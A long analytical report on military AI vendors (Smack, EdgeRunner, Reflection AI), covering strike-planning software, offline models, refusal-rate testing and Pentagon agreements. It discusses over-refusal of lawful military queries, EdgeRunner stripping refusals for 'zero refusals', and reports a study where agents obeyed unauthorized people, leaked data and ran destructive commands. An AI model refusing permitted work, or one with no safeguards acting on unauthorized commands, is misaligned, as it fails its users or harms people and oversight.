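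Then, at 06:10, Jet A develops a fault and returns to base. The commander has one bomb left for two targets. A third aircraft, Jet C, is 40 minutes from the depot, but it is supposed to escort a supply convoy.

| Plan | Radar | Launcher | Depot | What the commander gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Missile, 06:20 | Jet A, 06:30 | Jet B, 06:40 | Nothing |
| Send Jet B to the launcher | Missile, 06:20 | Jet B, 06:35 | Not hit | The depot survives until another raid |
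| Leave Jet B on the depot | Missile, 06:20 | Not hit | Jet B, 06:40 | The launcher escapes |
| Borrow Jet C | Missile, 06:20 | Jet B, 06:35 | Jet C, 06:50 | The convoy travels without an escort |

The times can be worked out with arithmetic, but the choice among the three repairs depends on what the launcher could do tomorrow and how dangerous the convoy's road is. Smack therefore wants the software to take into account the long-term plan as well as the positions of the jets.

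An experienced officer could solve this problem on a whiteboard. But with ten weapons and ten targets, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair them, even without considering timing. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that in a war with a major power, American forces would have to break into defended areas, strike, withdraw and then repeat the process. They would draw aircraft, sensors and supplies from around the world, and each munition might have to arrive within ten seconds of its assigned time. He said that planning one of these "pulses" now takes three to four days. If a sensor fails halfway through, the staff must either fix the plan without changing the strike time or work out how a new time would affect everyone else.

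*Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Vincent, 2026) gives the best account of Omega's components. Omega is a set of small, domain-specific models that use methods ranging from classical planning algorithms to reinforcement learning. The classical algorithms give the same answer every time and can show the steps that led to it. The models are small enough to run on computers at scattered sites. A site that loses its connection keeps planning within limits set by a higher headquarters and sends its data when communications return.

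Omega relies on other companies' software for much of the rest. According to notes on the Startup Defense podcast episode *Decision Dominance, Team Culture, and Smack Technologies with Andy Markoff*, Smack supplies the models and applications and expects to connect to products such as Palantir's for data and Onebrief's for briefing slides. Hegseth's order to keep military systems modular therefore helps Smack more than most of what he wrote about AI.

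### Training for a war that hasn't happened

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns to favor those that score well. Smack builds simulated wars for its software to practice in, and it seems to spend most of its effort making the simulations realistic.

The company starts by interviewing people who have planned or fought such operations. It turns their answers into rules and combines them with the physics of aircraft, weapons and sensors to produce a scenario. Experts then watch the scenario frame by frame and mark whatever would never happen. Smack corrects it and shows it to them again. Once they accept a scenario, the company generates thousands of variations on it to train the model.

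In the invented operation, an expert might object that no launcher crew would stay parked for ten minutes after watching their radar explode. In the next version, the crew would leave at once. After enough variations in distance, weather and number of jets, the model should learn to hit the radar and the launcher closer together in time, without the expert having to write that down as a rule.

Markoff says the hardest technical problem is deciding how much physics to simulate. In theory, a perfect simulation would rediscover the tactics that good officers already use, since most tactics come down to seeing and shooting first, but the computation would never finish. Smack therefore takes many tactics from its experts and uses detailed simulation only for questions the experts might get wrong.

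This makes Omega only as good as its simulated wars, and nobody can check those against a real one. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Markoff said there is no training set for World War Three. He was arguing against general-purpose models, but the lack of data is also a problem for his own. Omega is also limited by what its experts know. Smack often interviews its own sales and operations staff first, and Markoff, who left the Marines in 2017, admits that their knowledge goes out of date.

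Markoff gives two reasons not to build on a general language model. The first is that most of what officers know about fighting a major power is in their heads, not in the text that such models learn from. TBPN Digest's *SMAC Technologies raises $32M to build deep reinforcement learning models* (2026), an interview summary that misspells the company's name, reports him as saying that this makes language models the wrong tool for about 80 percent of military decisions, but gives no source for that number. The second, which he gave to Defense One, is that models like Claude can't weigh competing goals or work out which munition has to be where, at what time, and in contact with which sensor.

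The first argument is the better one. A large lab could connect a language model to a conventional planning program that does the scheduling. It would have more trouble getting a few dozen retired targeting officers to spend months correcting its simulations. But Markoff is comparing his product with Claude as a customer might use it off the shelf, and he has an obvious interest in the result. Smack doesn't seem to have published any test of Omega against a language model or a human staff.

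Markoff told Vincent that Omega does use another company's language model in "limited instances", for narrow tasks and with Smack's own data to ground the answers. Vincent's article doesn't name the model. A Pentagon lawyer would want to know which one it is, because a restriction in that company's license could also apply to Smack's product.

Smack calls itself the first frontier AI lab for national security, though its models are small and specialized. The label probably helps with investors.

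### Contracts and money since March 2025

Smack won its Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and delivered a working prototype by October. Reuters reported that the software cut a months-long planning process to about 15 minutes. The figure is hard to evaluate. Markoff told Military Times that people sometimes take "like a month" to build this kind of plan, which is less than the months Reuters reported. The 15 minutes also appears to be the time Omega needs to produce a plan. Officers still have to read it, argue about it and get it approved, which presumably took up some of the original months.

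Then progress stopped. The Marines had budgeted for full production in fiscal year 2027, and Smack received no clear direction from them through the winter.

On 2 March 2026, the first Monday after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Smack Technologies announced that it had raised $32 million in a round led by Geodesic Capital and Costanoa Ventures. The investors must have decided before the declaration, because a company can't raise that much over a weekend. The announcement also named two existing customers: the Joint Fires Network, a Pentagon program for sharing targeting information among the services, and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which tests new equipment and ideas.

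The meetings with the Marine Corps that Markoff described to Reuters came in the following weeks. They were about how fast Omega could go into production that year. Reuters put the gain at more than a year, but only because it dated fiscal 2027 a year late. Even if the Marines had bought Omega on the day the report came out, they would have been less than six months ahead of the earliest date in their own budget, 1 October 2026. If they had bought it in November, they would not have been ahead at all. (They may have planned to sign late in the fiscal year, in which case the gain would be larger, but Reuters was counting from the earliest date.)

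In July Smack announced two prototype contracts, one from the Joint Fires Network and one from the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. It had already named both as customers in March, so neither was a new customer. The contracts may be new, or Smack may have waited to publicize agreements it already had. The company told Stone that the two together were worth "more than seven figures". Taken literally, that means at least $10 million, but people use the phrase loosely, and Smack may have meant anything above $1 million.

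Smack raised another $61 million in August, bringing its total to about $93 million. By then it had 51 employees, up from 19 in April, and it planned to have roughly 85 by the end of the year. Some of the money will go toward Alpha, which is supposed to replace the improvised whiteboards that troops strap to their arms. Stone reported that Smack was aiming for 10 to 20 prototypes by about February 2027.

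Its sales have grown much more slowly. In March, Smack had contracts with the Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, and hoped to have contracts with all six branches of the military by the end of the year. When Markoff spoke to Military Times for its September article, Smack still had contracts with only those three branches and still hoped to reach all six by the end of the year.

Smack's most solid gain since the spring came on 26 October, when it announced an agreement with US Special Operations Command to build a prototype of Omega. The command appears to be a new customer. Markoff told Reuters in April that it had shown interest almost immediately after the break with Anthropic, so more than seven months passed between that interest and a signed agreement. The agreement is worth up to $7.5 million, but the Pentagon may have committed only a small part of that at signing, as it did with Anthropic's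 contract.

Smack does not appear to have won a production contract by early December. In September Markoff said the company was moving from prototypes to production, and in October he expected Omega to enter production with several branches "in the coming months". The Marines had always planned to buy it in the fiscal year that began in October, so the faster schedule he described in April has not so far led to an earlier purchase.

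### Smack's terms and the human check on targets

Smack doesn't seem to publish a usage policy. Neither of its funding announcements mentions any limit on what the military may do with its products, and the wording of its contracts doesn't appear to be public. The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use probably doesn't require the company to change its terms. Markoff told Cerebral Valley that Smack's software is for working out how to "crush our adversary" if war comes, and that people uncomfortable with that should work elsewhere. He also said that anyone who wants war has never experienced it.

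Smack sets no limits on Omega's use, so the military alone decides which uses are acceptable, which is the arrangement the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Smack also looks able to comply with NSPM-11, the president's order against remote off switches, because Omega can run on the military's own computers without a constant connection. The company would have to be careful with updates, since the order requires the government to know about and approve any material change, and Markoff told Vincent that Smack can retrain a single model and send it out quickly.

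The main objection to Omega is about speed. The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m as the Pentagon’s hurry becomes a battlefield-AI business* (2026) argues that the faster software recommends targets, the less chance a person has to intervene. Smack insists that a human stays in the loop, but that human may end up approving outputs that come too fast to question. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) raises a related concern about relying too heavily on numbers and algorithms, though it accepts that AI can speed up planning and take some of the load off commanders. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major writing in a Marine Corps University journal, studied an experimental system that also generates courses of action.

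The founders reply that they are removing people only from work that doesn't need them. In Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026), Markoff says that humans belong where they are "ethically and strategically valuable". TBPN Digest reports that he does not want to automate the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Alanis made a similar promise in January on the Robots and Red Tape podcast *Decision Dominance* (2026), whose notes describe cutting weeks of work to minutes while keeping human oversight.

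This is a good answer for long-range planning. If Omega drafts next month's strikes in 15 minutes, the staff has most of a month to examine them, and may well examine them better than a staff that spent the month drawing charts. The commander decides whether the staff uses the time this way. If the draft contained 400 strikes, one officer would need more than 33 hours to spend five minutes on each, which a headquarters can easily spare over a month. If the commander wanted the plan approved within an hour, that officer would have nine seconds per strike.

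That answer is weaker for decisions in the middle of a fight. Markoff told Military Times that when the question is what to do right now, "you only have a few seconds, and it only takes a few seconds." An officer with a few seconds can accept or reject a recommendation but can't investigate it. Smack could fairly say that in an emergency, such as an incoming missile, the officer would have the same few seconds without Omega, and worse options. This is less true of an attack that could wait ten minutes, and software that always has a new target ready makes waiting seem wasteful.

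More time would not catch every mistake. Omega starts from documents that staff upload. If one of them lists a school as a barracks, the software can schedule the strike perfectly and explain every step, and an officer who checks the explanation will find nothing wrong. Somebody has to go back to the original intelligence to catch the error. Markoff says Smack checks new data before training any model on it, which protects the training but doesn't show an officer whether a file identifies a particular building correctly.

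Alpha makes the question of human control harder. When Omega advises a headquarters, a person chooses the plan and other people carry it out. Smack announced in August that Alpha will bring the same reasoning to "warfighters and autonomous systems" at the front, where communications may be down. If an autonomous system is cut off from headquarters, no officer there can review Alpha's advice before the system acts on it. The announcement doesn't say which decisions such a system could make alone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves that to "appropriate" human judgment, and the president has ordered the department to rewrite the directive.

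## EdgeRunner AI and its offline military models

EdgeRunner AI, a company in Bellevue, Washington, makes on-device language models that answer questions and draft documents offline, much as ChatGPT does online. Tyler Saltsman, the chief executive, spent eight years as an Army officer and logistician, then worked for Amazon's cloud business and Stability AI, known for its image generators. His co-founder, Colton Malkerson, ran sales to large companies at Stability. GeekWire counted 21 employees when it profiled the firm, about as many as Smack, whose models schedule strikes, had in April.

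The product mostly does office work. Saltsman said in Fox Business' *Former Army officer develops offline AI for military use* that he had spent 80 percent of his time as an officer on planning and paperwork. A user loads a manual or an order, asks a question, and gets an answer with links to the supporting passages. The software also drafts operations orders, risk assessments and memos to generals. In spring 2026 the company added WarClaw, an agent (a program that carries out a series of steps on its own). WarClaw searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and prepares briefings in ordinary Microsoft programs, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Releases “WarClaw” for Agentic Decision Dominance at the Tactical Edge*.

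### What a soldier gains and loses by going offline

A soldier can't use a model in a distant data center without a connection to it. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, point out that an enemy can destroy the data center or the network that leads to it. Security rules also keep classified data off public networks, even in peacetime. All of them work for EdgeRunner, but military users also want models that work offline. Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026) reports that American special operators already use generative AI heavily for jobs such as allocating resources, and want the power of a giant data center on disconnected front lines.

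Saltsman adds that people who use ChatGPT, Grok or Claude hand over their data with every question. That is a good reason to keep soldiers off the public versions, but a much weaker argument against the Pentagon's earlier use of Claude on classified networks.

A model that fits on a laptop has to be far smaller than the ones in data centers, and smaller models generally contain less knowledge. EdgeRunner tries to compensate by training its models on military material. To test this approach, FitzGerald and colleagues compared their 20-billion-parameter model, EdgeRunner 20B, with OpenAI's GPT-5 on four tests: infantry and other combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations, and general military knowledge. They ran each test at three settings that control how long a model reasons before it answers.

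Of the 12 comparisons, EdgeRunner 20B did better in three, GPT-5 did better in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. This is impressive for a model that runs on a laptop. But a test with few questions can miss a real difference, and the cyber test had only 142. At the medium setting, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on that test, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

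The cyber test is also the only one that a person wrote without help from AI. EdgeRunner generated the other three with an adapted version of the system that had written its training questions, and Army officers then checked the results. The company removed questions that overlapped with the training data, but its model, unlike GPT-5, was still trained on similar questions.

Medicine was EdgeRunner's weakest subject. At the highest setting, its model made about 69 percent more errors than GPT-5. It's unclear how much this gap matters, because the company published only relative error rates, not how often GPT-5 got such questions wrong. A medic without a connection can't use GPT-5 anyway, and has to choose between the small model, a printed manual and memory.

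FitzGerald and colleagues accept that a cloud model may be better overall. They found that military training caused almost no loss in their model's general abilities, but they measured this against the small model they had started from. Their comparison with GPT-5 is also out of date, since *WARBENCH* (2026), a military benchmark from outside the company, tested GPT-5.4 Pro early this year. *WARBENCH* also covers three small models meant for local hardware, but none of EdgeRunner's.

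### Free models and their licenses

EdgeRunner adapts models made by other companies. EdgeRunner 20B began as gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. EdgeRunner then used a chain of language models to turn military documents into training data. One model summarized each document, another wrote questions and answers about it, and a third discarded or repaired the bad ones. This produced 1.6 million records. A second product, EdgeRunner Medium, began as Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral AI.

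The licenses on both starting models impose few restrictions. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and resell the model. OpenAI's accompanying *USAGE POLICY* is two sentences long and requires only that users obey the applicable law, which is almost exactly the Pentagon's standard of any lawful use. Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists Mistral Small under the same license, which it describes as permitting use "without any constraints". Mistral offers some of its other models, such as Mistral Large, under a more restrictive research license.

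OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss-20b sits oddly with its Pentagon deal, which relies on keeping its models in the cloud. Any contractor can download gpt-oss-20b, train it on field manuals and put it on an Army laptop, and OpenAI will see nothing. (EdgeRunner called its version a research model, and doesn't say which models its military customers now run.)

Stricter terms would not have helped much. Suppose OpenAI had banned the use of gpt-oss-20b for choosing targets, and an Army unit did so anyway on a disconnected laptop. OpenAI receives no data from models that other people host, so it couldn't detect this. If it found out from a newspaper, it could complain or sue, but it couldn't turn the model off. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access after release, even when somebody sets out to do harm. *Toward a Threat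 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists both problems, and the inability to monitor use, as general properties of open-weight models. OpenAI could write a stricter policy for its next release, but the Army would still have the old copy and the old license.

The Pentagon can therefore avoid a vendor's limits without a startup's help by using a model whose vendor has given up control. The U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* describes CamoGPT, a service that hosts open models from Meta, Google and Mistral and is run by a small team at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. The team didn't train its own models. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer there, said an Army-specific model would be much better at recognizing Army acronyms and giving advice based on doctrine.

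On 18 August 2026, EdgeRunner and the Army's AI2C announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model that they had trained partly on CamoGPT's data. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reported the company's claim that the model cut error rates by up to 37 percent on six new Army tests.

EdgeRunner doesn't seem to publish any terms of use, and it would have as much trouble enforcing them as OpenAI has with its own. Once the software is on a disconnected laptop, the only limits on its use are the military's own rules and the model's refusals.

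### Contracts, research agreements and the Navy's approval

EdgeRunner has announced work with most of the armed services, but only some of it is paid.

| Partner | Arrangement | Is EdgeRunner paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Space Force | Six-month contract, announced in April 2026 | Yes, but the amount isn't public |
| Special Operations Command and the Army's special forces school | A mix of contracts and research agreements | Partly, but the amounts aren't public |
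| Army and Air Force research laboratories | Research agreements, October 2025 | Not by the laboratories |
| Navy | Approval to use the software with Secret data, June 2026 | No purchase announced |
| Lockheed Martin and the Army | Work on a new command system | Unknown |
| Army AI center | Joint development of EdgeRunner-Camo, August 2026 | Not stated |

The Space Force contract is the clearest sale. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* describes a firm-fixed-price award, meaning the two sides agreed on the price in advance. The company was to install its platform on an IL5 system, which holds sensitive but unclassified data, and build agents for particular Space Force jobs. The only job named is acquisitions, where the agents would help officials buy things. Saltsman suspects the Anthropic dispute sped up the contract. Its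 six-month term would have ended around October, and EdgeRunner does not appear to have announced a larger contract since.

Saltsman told Reuters that he had waited more than a year for this contract. The Space Force bought through Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace of vendors that officials have already assessed. EdgeRunner AI (2025) announced that it had joined Tradewinds in late April 2025, less than a year before he spoke. His wait therefore began before the company joined the marketplace, and at least some of the delay was unrelated to how quickly the Space Force could sign.

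EdgeRunner began working with special forces before the break with Anthropic. In August 2025, Saltsman told Fox Business that his software was already on an overseas deployment with Special Operations Command under what he called a contract. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* says that the command and the special forces school work with EdgeRunner through contracts and research agreements, but does not specify which type of agreement each has.

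Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and data, but it can't pay the company. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Selected for Dual CRADAs with U.S. Army and U.S. Air Force* announced two. The Army agreement covers vision and language models for robots, and the Air Force one covers language models and agents for airmen and Space Force personnel. CRADAs and free trials can both give a small firm access to people who may later become customers, but a company can have many soldiers using its product and still have very little revenue. EdgeRunner has offered military users a free trial since July 2025, according to its *EdgeRunner Announces Public Beta for Military Users*.

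Defense One also reports that EdgeRunner is working with Lockheed Martin and the Army on Next Generation Command and Control, a system meant to connect units and their data. Lockheed holds the prototype agreement, worth $30 million according to Rune Technologies, another company on the team. Any payment to EdgeRunner would presumably come out of that. When Lockheed Martin (2026) reported on a live-fire exercise with the system in February, it credited Raft, Accelint and Rune with the AI-powered data and applications. EdgeRunner wasn't on that list, so its role may be small or may have started later.

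EdgeRunner has made its most visible progress with the Navy. Saltsman told Reuters in April that meetings with the Navy were now held several times a week, rather than monthly or every two weeks as before. He also expected IL6 approval, which covers Secret data, in three months instead of the usual 18 or more.

On 1 June, 53 days after the Reuters report, EdgeRunner AI announced the approval in *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate*, saying that Navy programs could now use their Secret data with the company's platform. The Navy also added the software to its register of approved applications. The forecast of this approval has held up better than anything else the three chief executives told Reuters.

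The length of the review is harder to establish because the announcement doesn't give a starting date. Saltsman said that EdgeRunner went from its founding to IL6 in under two years. A review of 18 months, his norm, would have had to begin within six months of the founding, when the company can't have had much to review. The review was therefore probably shorter than that, though it may have been well under way by April.

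The approval lets Navy programs use the software but doesn't require any to buy it. Defense One reports that EdgeRunner and the Navy are working to put the software on submarines and warships, where the case for an offline model is strong. EdgeRunner does not appear to have announced a Navy production contract as of early December.

Second Front, which helps other companies get their software approved, lists EdgeRunner as a business partner. The April report presents Tyler Sweatt of Second Front and Saltsman as separate sources on a surge in demand, but each benefits when the other's business looks good.

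### The test of 221 questions

In March 2026, just after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, EdgeRunner published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals, replies in which a model says it won't answer for reasons of safety or policy. The researchers asked Army veterans to write 221 queries that were realistic, common, and likely to make a model refuse. The main author of the queries had spent 20 years in the Special Forces.

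The company put the questions to 31 public models and three of its own. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second language model classified any reply containing one as a refusal, a vague deflection or an honest admission of ignorance. Blank replies had their own category. All other replies counted as answers, whether or not they were correct.

| Model | Maker | Queries answered |
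|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | EdgeRunner, from a Mistral model | 63.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner, from an OpenAI model | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 3.0% |
| GPT 5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 11 times as many of the queries as GPT 5.2, although the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic for being too restrictive and replaced it with OpenAI on classified networks. About 13 percent of Claude's replies were blank, probably because of filters that Anthropic could remove for a military customer, and without them Claude might have answered more. DeepSeek scored highest among the public models, but the Pentagon is unlikely to put a Chinese company's model on a classified network.

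Training on 1.6 million military records taught EdgeRunner's 20B model about the Army but didn't make it less likely to refuse questions on the subject. It answered no more of the queries than the OpenAI model it was based on. EdgeRunner Medium answered far more, probably because it was built on a Mistral model. Mistral says that it doesn't tune its models for safety and leaves that to its users.

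The scores don't measure how often soldiers will meet a refusal in practice, because the veterans chose queries that models were likely to refuse. If one query in 100 from a real headquarters were of this kind, a model that refused 97 percent of them would refuse about one percent of all queries. Defense One overlooked this when it reported that agents based on well-known models reject military commands "some 98 percent of the time". The worst model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, refused 98.2 percent of the test queries, while many well-known models answered 40 percent or more.

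The scores also depend heavily on the exact questions. EdgeRunner had language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' queries. GPT 5.2 answered 15.9 percent of these, and DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7 percent. The order of the models stayed much the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a product meant to fix the problem they describe. It keeps its main test set private, citing national security, though members of the military and civil servants can ask to audit it. It will share a simpler set of 1,047 machine-written questions, but some of them cannot be answered. The tested models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones behave. The results also do not cover any special versions that the large labs may have supplied to the government.

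EdgeRunner then removed most of the refusals from its own 20B model, with a small reported loss of accuracy. When it announced the Space Force contract the next month, it still argued that adjusted commercial models refuse too often and that the military needs models built for it from the ground up, which would also be a much bigger contract.

### Permission to use a model, and a model that will do the work

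The Pentagon had been worrying about refusals too. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that would have required the company to supply "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this wording came from a Pentagon draft and that it rejected it. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had sued only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew this within hours, and said days later that it wasn't final. The signed version from 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text, so the public can't check what OpenAI agreed to deliver. It is fairly clear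 what the Pentagon wanted, because OpenAI attributes the wording to the department.

The Pentagon had reason to ask, because a model can refuse requests that its contract permits. The license on gpt-oss-20b allows every lawful military use, but the model answered only three percent of the veterans' queries. Models from Anthropic, which wanted to forbid two uses by contract, answered many more.

Working offline protects users from a vendor who changes the rules, but it also leaves them with the model's behavior as of the day it was installed, until someone updates it. Suppose a bomb disposal sergeant on a remote base asks an offline model how insurgents usually trigger a certain kind of roadside bomb. The model refuses, even though the question is lawful and the license permits it. With a cloud model, the sergeant's unit could complain and the vendor might loosen a filter that afternoon. The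 offline model will keep refusing until someone brings an update to the base.

FitzGerald and colleagues base their case against refusals on situations like this. Military work is violent, soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and a refusal in an emergency could get someone killed. Companies also designed these refusals to stop members of the public from learning to do things like make a bomb. They make much less sense for a sergeant who has been trained to take bombs apart, answers to a commander, and can go to prison for misusing what the model provides.

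One argument for keeping some refusals is that little else can stop misuse on a disconnected laptop. No vendor monitors its use, and a commander may not check the logs for weeks, if ever. A soldier could ask for help with a crime, or an enemy could capture the machine. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none.

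The sergeant's case is a good argument against refusing whole topics, but it doesn't justify the "zero refusals" that EdgeRunner recommends for closed military models, because a model that never refuses will also help with unlawful requests. EdgeRunner's test contains only queries that the company considers legitimate, so a model that answered everything, including a request to plan a massacre, would get a perfect score. A better test would include unlawful requests and give credit for refusing them.

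*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws multiple-choice questions from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, because existing safety tests ignored the rules soldiers follow. A model that knows those rules could in principle refuse to plan an attack on a hospital and still help a sergeant with lawful tasks. But answering a multiple-choice question is easier than recognizing an unlawful order in a long planning document, and the model often lacks the facts that make a strike unlawful.

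Agents carry more risk because they act as well as answer. Saltsman says a person stays in charge. EdgeRunner's agents are supposed to work on their own to save the operator time, but Defense One reports that they can't adopt just any strategy without the operator's permission, and that the company designed their steps to be auditable. These controls are the closest thing to a usage limit that EdgeRunner has stated in public, but they don't restrict what the operator may tell an agent to do.

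The protection depends on how often the agent asks for approval and how carefully the operator reads. An officer who approves a plan to "summarize today's intelligence reports" has authorized dozens of small steps without seeing them. WarClaw is based on OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. In March, researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere ran agents in OpenClaw with Claude and Kimi, a Chinese model. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. EdgeRunner says it has hardened the framework, and a machine without a network connection is harder for outsiders to reach. The company doesn't seem to have published a similar test of WarClaw.

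## Reflection AI and the other firms that sought work

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies, including Reflection AI, to put their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. Reflection AI was a New York startup that had not yet released a model, while the other seven companies are tech giants or leading AI labs.

### The agreements of 1 May

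*Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI, SpaceX and Google already had deals for classified work. Google's deal was four days old. The company signed it on the afternoon of 27 April while some of its researchers were protesting against it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

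| Company | What it mainly offers | Agreement on classified AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | 27 February |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Grok models | February |
| Google | Gemini models | 27 April |
| Nvidia | AI chips and open-weight models | New on 1 May |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | New on 1 May |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | New on 1 May |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | New on 1 May |
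| Reflection AI | Open-weight models, not yet released | New on 1 May |

The Pentagon disclosed little beyond the companies' names. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover IL6, for Secret data, and IL7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive, or whether or how much it was paying. A spokesperson said that some companies were already under contract and others were still finalizing the details.

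Breaking Defense describes the companies' AI as approved for these networks. For Reflection, that approval can't have included the usual security review, because DISA authorizes products and Reflection had no model of its own to submit. Presumably, the company got permission to bring a model later, and that model would still need to be reviewed.

The usage terms are almost as obscure. The Pentagon's announcement refers to "lawful operational use", as Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth. *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Currier, 2026), a repost of a New York Times article, reports that, according to the Pentagon, the companies agreed to "any lawful use". The wording in Google's deal is reportedly "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. These may be three descriptions of the same clause, but a lawyer could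 argue that "operational" excludes some uses, such as monitoring the Pentagon's own staff. Of the eight contracts, only OpenAI's has become public, and only in part.

The eight contracts are probably not identical. OpenAI's cloud-only safeguards can't apply to an open-weight supplier such as Reflection. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mostly rent out computers, so a clause about what a model may do would matter less to them than one about who can switch off a server.

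Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued with Amodei over missile defense, explained the choice of companies on CNBC that morning. He said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", so the Pentagon had signed makers of proprietary models, infrastructure companies and open-source companies. He called the open-source part a new effort for the department, though the Army's CamoGPT service already hosted open models.

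An open-weight supplier addresses Michael's complaint about Anthropic especially well, because no company can take back a model that the military has already copied. This is the best explanation for Reflection's place on the list, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon chose a company that had no model to copy.

### How Reflection became a $25 billion company

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection in early 2024. The company spent its first year building programs that write software. One of them, Asimov, ran on other companies' models, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In October 2025 Reflection repositioned itself as the American rival to DeepSeek, the Chinese lab known for its open-weight models. It planned to publish its models' weights but keep its datasets and full training process private, and to make money by selling AI systems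 to companies and governments, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*. Reflection says on its website that its larger ambition is to "build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone".

Investors funded this plan long before they could test the result. Reflection had raised $130 million by March 2025, at a valuation of about $545 million. That October it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. FutureSearch dates a third round, of roughly $2.5 billion, to March 2026 and puts the valuation before the new money at $25 billion, about 46 times what it was a year earlier. Laskin, however, told CNBC in April that the company was still raising that round.

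Nvidia put about $800 million into the October round. Particle.news lists 11 other backers, including the venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

Reflection is still fairly small by headcount, with around 230 employees in July 2026, up from roughly 60 the previous fall. But it has $4.6 billion in funding, about 50 times what Smack has raised, and most of that goes to computing. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection pays roughly $150 million a month to rent chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, so Smack's entire funding would cover about 19 days of rent.

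That lease makes Reflection an odd addition to a list meant to give the Pentagon independent suppliers. Reflection rents computers from SpaceX, uses Nvidia's chips and money, and trained its first model partly on cloud services from Google and Amazon. All four companies are on the same list. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) puts the SpaceX lease at $6.3 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so Reflection is guaranteed only about $450 million worth of computing at any moment. If the lease ended, the military could keep using a Reflection model it had already installed, but it might wait a long time for the next one.

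In January Antonoglou said Reflection hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). In June, a month after the Pentagon's announcement, the company's page on Hugging Face, where developers publish such models, still listed none.

### Beam, the model that arrived in October

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October, five and a half months after the agreement. Beam fell short of Antonoglou's hope. It scored 30 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and ranked tenth among open-weight models. The leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. Forlini reports that on Reflection's own tests, Beam did about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its maker had already replaced. FutureSearch cites a report that a larger version should follow in early 2027.

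The comparison that matters to the Pentagon is less harsh than these, because its realistic alternatives are American. The most obvious is Muse Spark Open, which Meta released a day before Beam's weights appeared and which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, points out that Meta's license requires a company with more than $20 million in revenue to get a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service. Products built on the model must also display its name. Beam is released under Apache 2.0, the same permissive license as the OpenAI model that EdgeRunner adapted.

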